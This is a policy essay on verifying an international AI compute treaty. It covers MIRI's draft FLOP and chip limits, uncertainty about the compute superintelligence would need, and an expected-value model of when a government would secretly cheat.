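# Setting AI treaty verification by what the most optimistic potential violator believes

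## What a compute treaty limits and what inspectors must find

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Its supporters want it to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Like an arms control agreement, it needs verification, in which each party uses inspections and intelligence work to check that the others comply. Verification never finds everything. If a government could hide 10,000 advanced AI chips from inspectors, negotiators would have to decide whether that gap is tolerable or defeats the treaty.

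One argument holds that verification should be able to catch the smallest project that the most optimistic potential violator would think worth running. This is the violator that expects superintelligence soonest and with the least compute. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, so a government deciding whether to cheat can act only on what it expects. If it is convinced that 10,000 chips would suffice, it has a motive to hide 10,000 chips, whether or not it is right, and the other parties will not trust a treaty whose inspectors would miss them.

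Ten thousand is a small number compared with the existing black market. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Evading export controls is presumably easier for smugglers than evading a treaty would be for a state that has opened its data centres to inspection. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips would already be missing from official records when inspectors started work.

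### Counting computation and chips

During training, computers adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This equals the number of chips, times the speed of each in FLOP per second, times the share of that speed actually used, times the duration of the run.

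Chips differ in computing power, so treaty drafters count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, which performs 990 trillion (about 10^15) operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million, not including the building or electricity.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate how much computation a small cluster could perform. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed, and 50 percent utilisation, which cancels that gain, so each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen chips would then need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. On the same assumptions, 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 in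 about 28 hours and perform roughly 3 × 10^26 in a year.

Drafters concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI are much harder to track. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset and send it abroad in seconds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists that does not state UN policy, describes computing power as something that frontier developers need, that sits in large buildings, and that governments can withhold and inspectors can count. It also comes from very few suppliers. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues add that one firm, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce those chips.

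Verification is still difficult. The board points out that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Devices built into the chips could in principle report how owners use them, but experts disagree about whether such devices would work between rival states. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to make them work, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

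### From diplomacy to a draft text

No compute treaty is in force, and governments have not agreed on any limit to training compute. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. These steps might lead to verification one day, but none of them sets a numerical limit on chips or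 FLOP.

Only drafts from outside government give numbers. The main example below is the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The AI Futures Project describes a different design in AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 while companies scale up slowly and publish all their AI research.

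In the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states and make up its initial Executive Council, which acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body registers chips, reviews training runs and coordinates inspections. The draft's limits depend mainly on four numbers.

| What the number applies to | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may exceed it |
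| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may exceed it |
| A training run | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need advance approval and monitoring |
| A cluster of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must house larger clusters in declared, monitored facilities |

The 10^24 FLOP limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. MIRI chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the parameters of many of these, and no treaty can recall them. The agreement therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP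 on post-training, the additional training that improves a finished model.

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the training code and a compute estimate, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The Technical Body could make exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, some of which could exceed the general limit.

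The rule on clusters gives inspectors something to count. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. It would also submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the Technical Body certified its destruction. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) later found a gap in this definition.

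Limits on hardware would not hold for long if the methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so the size of cluster that poses a concern shrinks at the same rate. Their draft therefore restricts research into more efficient general-purpose training, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors inside high-risk organisations would support these restrictions, which are the hardest part of the scheme to verify. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large research effort, but admit that a search for an alternative to today's methods might involve only a few people with ordinary computers.

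The draft relies on satellites and other intelligence, whistleblowers, and challenge inspections to find undeclared chips. Parties must offer whistleblowers asylum or similar protection. A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

The MIRI draft's council acts by consensus and initially has two members, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text with the same FLOP and chip limits, avoids this weakness by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide. Under the MIRI draft, the search for a secret American or Chinese project would fall largely to the other side's intelligence agencies. The draft provides for this by having both countries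 run their own verification efforts and requiring the Technical Body to pass them everything it learns.

### Cap, floor and target

Discussions of such a treaty often confuse three quantities. The training cap is the largest training run that the treaty permits, 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft. (The draft's separate 10^22 FLOP threshold is the size at which a developer needs approval for a run.) The monitoring floor is the smallest collection of chips that owners must declare and open to inspection. The draft requires this for any collection above 16 H100-equivalents. The detection target is the size of covert project that inspectors must be able to find, with a stated probability and within a stated time.

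A detection target might require inspectors to have a 90 percent chance of finding any covert project of 10,000 H100-equivalents within six months. The size, probability and deadline all matter. Ten thousand of these chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days and twelve times as much in a year, so the longer inspectors take to find a project, the more dangerous it becomes.

The cap and the floor bind the parties, while the target is a standard for the inspectors, and a treaty can define the floor exactly without setting a target. Article V of the MIRI draft, which deals with clusters, sets no probability or deadline for discovering an undeclared cluster. The accompanying notes give rough estimates that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000. The drafters are unsure about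 sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. In its discussion of the thresholds, MIRI writes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The 10,000 hidden chips in the opening example are therefore near the limit of what the drafters think inspectors can find, and about 600 times the floor.

A floor that far below what inspectors can detect is still useful. Any larger undeclared cluster is itself a breach, so inspectors who find one need not prove what its owner was computing. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence. A low floor makes concealment laborious too. A violator who wanted to keep 10,000 chips in lots no larger than 16 would need 625 sites, and would break the treaty anyway by networking them. But a rule that inspectors cannot enforce gives the other parties little assurance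 that nobody is cheating. Negotiators have sometimes preferred to prohibit only what they could detect. Scher and colleagues note that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

The most bullish potential violator's beliefs should determine the detection target, which in turn limits the monitoring floor. If some government believes that 1,000 chips would be enough, inspectors have to be able to find a project of that size. A floor of 5,000 chips would be useless, because the government could assemble the whole project without declaring anything. The floor has to be below the target, and how far below depends on how easily a violator could split a project into smaller pieces.

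The training cap also protects against accidents, and the beliefs of potential violators are a poor guide to setting it for that purpose. A developer who neither wants nor expects to build superintelligence could train a model far more capable than anyone predicted, because nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason for a numerical limit. Deterrence doesn't prevent such accidents, because the developer does not think of the run as cheating. If every government overestimated the compute needed for superintelligence, a cap based on their estimates would permit the run it was supposed to prevent. To guard against accidents, the cap has to stay below the amount of compute that would actually suffice.

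## Why nobody can state the true training requirement

The case for planning around a violator's beliefs starts from the premise that nobody knows the true training requirement, which is the compute that would suffice to build superintelligence with the methods, data and existing models available. Published figures for human-level or superhuman AI run from about 10^23 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take less than three hours to reach the lower figure and about 127 years to reach the higher. Better measurement could reduce the part of this spread that comes from poor data. The rest is harder to remove, because the requirement depends on methods that keep changing and on discoveries that researchers may not have made yet.

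### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are the main tool that developers use to forecast what a larger model will be like. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. The curve describes the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text that it did not see in training. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the formula gives the lowest loss that a developer can expect from a given budget.

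MIRI points out that a loss figure means little until somebody ties it to real-world abilities. Researchers can check whether loss, or compute, tracks scores on a benchmark (a standard test), but this helps only if the benchmark matches the work that matters, and few benchmarks do. Researchers cannot make even that check for superintelligence, because no such system exists and nobody knows what loss it would have.

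In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it fairly easy to forecast how much compute the world will have, since the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. They consider it hard to predict what capabilities that compute will produce. Scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges, but simple versions sometimes break down, and superintelligence may be far outside the range that anyone has tested.

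Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* tries to derive a requirement from loss anyway, using scaling laws to estimate how much training would make a model's writing indistinguishable from a person's. A model that could pass for a scientist over the length of a whole paper could presumably write the paper. The estimate is an upper bound, since a model might do the work without imitating anybody perfectly. Epoch therefore shifts its distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, scaling it by 5/7 around that point, to give lower values more probability. The size of the shift is a modelling choice. The bound also applies only to matching humans, whereas superintelligence has to exceed them.

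Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. A company forecasting its own next model can accept this assumption because it knows which methods it will use. Treaty negotiators would have to forecast the whole field, including laboratories they cannot see. MIRI concludes that scaling laws do not work for this purpose while methods are improving so quickly.

### How fast the requirement falls

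The MIRI draft takes its threefold annual decline in the compute needed for a given capability from Ho and colleagues (2024). Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Several other estimates are close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a twofold to sixfold decline. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a decline of about 3.5-fold from the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It divides that growth rate by the responsiveness of task length to compute, subtracts the growth of compute, and attributes the remainder to better software. The result includes post-training, but its responsiveness figure comes from only two model families.

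MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a much faster decline in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, using models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level on a capability index, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median line implies a 16-fold decline each year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement implies about 60-fold. The post predicted a decline of roughly 20-fold for the year ahead, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. One objection is that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make the decline look faster than it is.

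In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho found that published estimates of software progress, with their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Trend lines fitted to a handful of AI models are noisy and occasionally produce absurd estimates, such as 30,000-fold. More elaborate statistical models need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's own assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than that model suggests. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

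Estimates disagree at least as much when researchers measure something slightly different. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that models at a fixed training budget improved by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, giving priority to the compute needed to run models rather than train them. The pooled rate was about 2.5-fold a year, within a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

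These differences compound. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP today, a thousand times the MIRI draft's training cap.

| Annual decline | Requirement after one year | After two years | Time until it reaches 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 10^25 | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.7 years |

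MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after drafting. At the fastest rate, a cap with a thousandfold margin could be obsolete by the time inspectors started work.

There are two reasons to doubt that these rates would carry over to superintelligence. First, they describe how little compute developers need to reproduce abilities that some model already has. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it copied while using 3 percent of the compute. No superintelligence exists to copy, so a violator could not use distillation for the final stage of development.

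Growing compute may also explain part of what looks like better software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. At 10^23 FLOP, the estimated saving exceeds 20,000-fold, mostly from switching to transformers and better balancing model size and data, but this is a very long extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP. If the pattern holds, some improvements help mainly in large training runs. A treaty that kept runs below 10^24 FLOP would then slow the decline in required compute even if researchers kept publishing.

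### Post-training, inference and open models

The requirement would be hard to state even if methods stopped improving, because a developer can add capability after pre-training. One analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the transformer had been. According to another listed there, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Ho regards post-training as a serious gap in the efficiency estimates, since developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already conceded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the size of a pre-training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk,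 and that agreements might one day have to cover post-training and inference.

Inference means running a finished model. A developer can get better answers without further training by letting the model reason for longer, so compute used to run a model can partly replace compute used to train it. A requirement in training FLOP is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how much inference the developer can run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that if a model became dangerous only with a great deal of inference, that much inference might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But inference is getting cheaper as well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. Their estimate includes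 gains from better chips, which the MIRI draft would restrict.

A violator might also build an AI that can do AI research instead of training superintelligence directly. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, so an automated researcher could produce rapid progress through inference alone. It is unclear whether such progress would sustain itself. Tadepalli models a laboratory with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, in which better AI speeds up AI research. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over more kinds of research task and each chip delivers more research, both quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations.

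Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. The model also leaves out the need for compute for training runs and experiments, which could halt the process. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty over the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. So the disputed rates in the table above determine how quickly the requirement falls, and also influence whether a violator could stop after building an automated researcher and leave the remaining work to it.

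Released models lower the requirement further. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A violator who starts from such a model does not have to repeat its training. How much compute this saves depends on how close the model is to superintelligence. If superintelligence needs 10^27 FLOP, starting from DeepSeek-R1, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, saves less than half a percent. If it needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the saving is 80 percent. This subtraction probably understates the benefit, because a violator could also use the model to write training data and assist with research.

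### Brains, scenarios and new paradigms

Around 2020, forecasters used the human brain to estimate the training requirement. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation the brain performs, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on the report to investigate when AI might match human abilities. The brain's computation is relevant because the hardware a system needs for training is related to the hardware it needs to run. In the simplest version, the forecaster multiplies the brain's speed by the time a person spends learning. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* takes this approach and puts 30 years of human learning at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The essay adds that neural networks trained with this much compute already have much of human ability, though not all of it. The brain is evidence that some method can reach human level with that much compute, but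 AI developers may not know that method, and the estimate does not count whatever evolution contributed before the learning began.

Forecasts that extend present-day development give far higher numbers. *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, OpenBrain's model of late 2025 at 10^27 and the next generation at 10^28. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives 4 × 10^28 FLOP for Agent-5, the scenario's superintelligence. These figures are assumptions made for a story, though a carefully researched one. The AI 2040 forecasters also disagree about what a covert project could achieve. In *Additional research for Plan A* they say that "many on our team had different intuitions" and that their uncertainty remains substantial.

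The lowest estimates come from people who expect a different kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level system at human speed. He calls 10^14 operations a second a very conservative upper bound on the speed required, and one such card, the RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10^13. He also estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, despite having 100 trillion synapses. A commenter on the post objected that the comparison overstates the card's performance, because graphics cards reach their advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication and brain activity is sparse.

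Byrnes's figure is for running such a system, and training it would take more. If it could learn as efficiently as a person, 30 years of learning at the card's speed would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft lets owners keep undeclared, could in principle perform that in about two months. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes discusses the old scenario in which a small team with very little compute goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. Anyone who finds that scenario plausible has little reason to think a cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent superintelligence.

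History gives some reason to doubt that a new paradigm will need far less compute. In the *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* discussion, a defender of Plan A replies that sudden architectural leaps that work with far less compute than the frontier uses are historically rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small covert project would therefore struggle to find the next one, although it could use a discovery published by someone else. Both points make a low-compute paradigm less likely but don't rule it out, since simple inventions such as wheeled suitcases sometimes arrive decades late.

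### MIRI's gamble

MIRI treats its own limits as bets. Adopting the cap of 10^24 FLOP would mean betting that nobody could train superintelligence with that much compute using the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. The approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP is a further bet that illicit research done after the agreement takes effect would not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train superintelligence.

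MIRI defends its caution by comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. Existing models add to its worry, because AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and MIRI finds it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research autonomously within a couple of years. The dangerous level is presumably above the frontier but may not be far above it, so MIRI wants new models to stay below the frontier. Barnett applies the same reasoning to timing, advising governments to act before the evidence is clear because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

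The fog analogy supports braking, but not knowing the requirement gives no reason to prefer a cap of 10^24 FLOP to one of 10^23 or 10^20. MIRI chose its figures partly by looking at existing models and partly by weighing the drawbacks of lower limits. A very low cap would rule out much useful AI, and an approval threshold below 10^22 FLOP might catch hobbyists by accident. MIRI gave little weight to whether inspectors could enforce the limits, even though a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000.

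Taking precautions about the true training requirement is different from planning around what a potential violator believes it to be. Suppose superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP, but one government is convinced that 10^24 would be enough. A training cap of 10^26 would be safe, because no run below it could succeed. Inspectors would still have to look for secret projects of 10^24 FLOP, because that government would have a motive to start one. If instead the true requirement were 10^24 and every government believed it was 10^28, the same cap would permit a catastrophe, even though nobody would have a motive to cheat on a small scale.

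The two arguments also need different evidence. Experiments and forecasts can help estimate the true requirement, whereas learning what a government believes takes diplomacy and intelligence work. Better science could make MIRI's precaution unnecessary by showing that the requirement is high, but it would justify relaxing the detection target only if potential violators accepted the result.

### How far the range could narrow

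Nobody knows the requirement today, but researchers might be able to predict it later. MIRI suggests that if a halt were in place and progress on algorithms and data had effectively stopped, "maybe we could make some solid predictions". Researchers could then run permitted experiments with fixed methods and measure how performance changed with compute, which would remove the largest source of disagreement. They would still have to work out how loss or benchmark scores relate to superintelligence. The training cap would also forbid the large runs that could confirm their forecast, so a prediction about 10^27 FLOP would rest on experiments at a thousandth of that scale.

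Past training runs already rule out some low values for the requirement. None of the models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 was superintelligent, so 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods their developers used. This evidence weakens as methods improve. If a 10^26 FLOP run fails to produce superintelligence, that rules out about 10^25 FLOP with the methods of two years later if the requirement falls threefold a year, but only 10^24 if it falls tenfold and about 3 × 10^22 if it falls 60-fold. Past runs also show only the capabilities that developers got out of those models, and better post-training could get more.

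A forecaster might defend a dated claim such as "10^24 FLOP is very unlikely to be enough with published methods". No experiment could support the same claim about unpublished methods. A government with a secret research programme might have found a better method, or might wrongly believe it had, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

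## How beliefs decide whether a state cheats

A government considering a covert project can estimate how many chips it could hide, how long inspectors would take to find them and how other countries would react. Its scientists can only offer an opinion on whether the hidden chips would be enough, which they may have based on published forecasts, secret experiments or wishful thinking. The government learns whether they were right only after it has broken the treaty.

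### The decision as a formula

Suppose the government compares a covert project with simply complying, and counts compliance as zero. The project can end in three ways. Inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies may catch it before it succeeds, so that the government gets a penalty and no prize. It may stay hidden and produce superintelligence. Or it may stay hidden and fail, which costs only the money. A government that goes by expected value cheats when

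p(1 − d)B − dL − K > 0

Here p is the government's own estimate of the chance that the hidden chips would produce superintelligence if nobody interfered, and d is the chance that somebody would catch the project first. B is the value of the prize, L is the government's loss if the project is discovered, and K is the cost of the project, which the government pays in every case.

The formula leaves out the true requirement, which determines whether the project succeeds but comes into play only after the government has made its choice. If two governments were able to hide identical clusters and had read the same published research, one might cheat while the other complied because their scientists disagreed about what the clusters could do.

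The other terms also depend on what the government believes. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding the project but the government thinks the chance is 20 percent, it will act on the 20 percent. A secret detection method can catch a violator, but it cannot deter one that doesn't know about it. Inspectors who want to prevent cheating therefore have to show potential violators some of what they can do.

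### A worked example

In this illustration, the prize is worth 100, the penalty is 50, the cost is 2 and the chance of detection is 0.2. A sceptical government thinks its hidden chips have a 1 percent chance of producing superintelligence. Its expected prize is 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8, against an expected penalty of 10 and a cost of 2. The total is −11.2, so it complies. A bullish government with the same chips puts the chance at 30 percent. Its expected prize is 24 and the total is +12, so it cheats.

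Rearranging the formula gives the believed chance of success at which cheating starts to pay:

p > (dL + K) / ((1 − d)B)

With these figures, that is 12/80, or 15 percent. A government could therefore give its project only a 20 percent chance of working and still think the gamble worthwhile.

The other parties could deter the bullish government by improving detection or raising the penalty. Its expected gain from cheating falls to zero if the chance of detection rises from 0.2 to 0.35, or if the penalty rises from 50 to 110. Above either figure, it expects to lose by cheating. In general, the chance of detection must reach (pB − K)/(pB + L) to eliminate the expected gain.

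| Believed chance of success | Detection needed with a penalty of 50 | Detection needed with a penalty of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 13% | 7% |
| 30% | 35% | 20% |
| 50% | 48% | 30% |
| 100% | 65% | 47% |

A government in the top row would not cheat even with no chance of being caught, because the expected prize only just covers the cost. Further down, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises quickly and then levels off. Even a government certain of success loses the prize if inspectors catch it, so finding two-thirds of covert projects would be enough to deter it. This reassuring result depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence is worth 1,000 instead of 100 and the penalty stays at 50, inspectors need an 85 percent chance of catching a government that thinks it has a 30 percent chance of success, and a 95 percent chance for one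 that is certain of success.

The left-hand side of the formula rises with p. If several governments face the same prize, penalty, cost and chance of detection, the one with the highest p will be the first to find cheating worthwhile, so a treaty that deters that government also deters the others. Verification therefore has to be strong enough to deter the most optimistic actor capable of cheating.

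Comparing governments by optimism alone works only if everything else is equal. A government that gives its project only a 10 percent chance may already be under such heavy sanctions that it would lose only 5 from further punishment, instead of 50. Its expected gain is then 8 − 1 − 2 = 5, so it cheats, although a government with the same opinion and more to lose would comply. Strictly, verification has to deter whichever government has the most to gain overall, which may not be the most optimistic one.

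### Where the argument comes from

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. It is a reconstruction, and parts of it can be found separately in work written for other purposes.

In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret AI projects, and to want to check compliance to its own satisfaction. But they base their numerical limits on the planners' uncertainty, without considering what a violator might believe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses the same reasoning in its first article, which bars parties from work that materially advances towards superintelligence because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

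Other planners assume the worst about a violator's conduct or about the inspectors' tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, makes pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification will be, technically and politically, so that its conclusions will be robust. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The planners think they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. They assume that China hides the rest and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI possible, and they calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

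This assumes the worst about how hard China would try, but uses the planners' own estimate of how far it would get. A Chinese government deciding whether to cheat would use its own estimate. The AI 2040 forecasters estimate that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, sixfold, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would need 36 years to do what would otherwise take one, or 12 years at the optimistic end of the interval. Scientists who thought that progress depended mainly on ideas might believe that each tenfold cut slowed it only 1.5-fold, in which case they would tell their government to expect success in a little over two years.

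The most similar argument is in a passage from the AI 2040 scenario that a commenter quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. To win, a covert project would have to stay hidden and make fast enough progress. The planners put the chance of this at under 10 percent and conclude that the project "would not be worth taking in the first place". In the formula, their figure corresponds to p(1 − d), the chance of both escaping detection and succeeding.

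Like the formula, the passage treats cheating as a gamble, but it again uses the planners' own probability. Even a gamble with a low probability of success can be attractive if the prize is large enough. In the worked example, cheating is worthwhile only if the combined chance exceeds 12 percent, so a government that agreed with the planners would comply. If the prize were worth 1,000, the threshold would be only 1.2 percent, and the same government might cheat.

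### What the prize is worth

Governments may disagree as much about the value of winning as about their chances of winning. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a government convinced enough about advanced AI to take its dangers seriously would also realise that military and economic predominance was at stake. He concluded that any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable in the early phase around superintelligence, because breaking out would be too easy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this as an example of the view that an arms race rules out stopping.

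If Aschenbrenner is right, a treaty attracts the governments with the most reason to cheat on it. Governments that think superintelligence is close have strong reasons both to sign and to cheat, while those that think it is remote have little reason to do either. A planner could not rely on the average government's scepticism, because the political will for a treaty would arise only once governments had become more bullish.

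Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from similar assumptions and reach the opposite conclusion. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what is at stake. A system able to overpower a rival superpower's armed forces could also destroy its own developer if the developer lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew too fast for other states to keep up, which is also when, in theory, the developer is most likely to lose control. If progress were gradual, rivals could build their own systems and stay roughly level.

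A government that thinks it might lose control of a superintelligence values the prize at less than B. Let q be its estimate of the chance of losing control, and H the harm it would then suffer. The prize is worth (1 − q)B − qH. In the worked example, the bullish government stops wanting to cheat once it values the prize at 50 or less. If H is 400, a 10 percent chance of losing control is enough to deter it, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. So a government can be very bullish about compute and still comply because it fears losing control. The main concern is a government that expects to get superintelligence from a small cluster and to control it.

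Katzke and Futerman give two further reasons against racing. Rivals might attack a project that threatened their nuclear deterrents, which raises the penalty. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the people running it enormous power, at the expense of democratic checks and balances. That should deter a democracy, but an autocrat might see it as a benefit.

They think a state could probably not keep a superintelligence project secret because of the scale it would require. This argument is less persuasive for this problem, because a bullish government disagrees about the required scale. If it thinks 1,000 chips would be enough, it does not need a conspicuous data centre, and it will expect inspectors to have trouble finding the site. Believing that fewer chips are needed can therefore encourage cheating in two ways, by raising p and by lowering d. If the bullish government in the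 example thought a smaller cluster was just as promising and would cut its chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.1, its expected gain would rise from 12 to 20.

### Reasons to cheat without expecting superintelligence

The formula assumes that a hidden project is worthless if it falls short of superintelligence, which may be wrong. The commenter who quoted the AI 2040 passage argued that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would win by signing the deal and running a covert project even if the project failed. This argument counts a benefit of signing as a benefit of cheating, since the deal would slow America whether or not China complied. If getting caught would end the deal, China would also lose the slowdown, which gives it an extra reason to comply.

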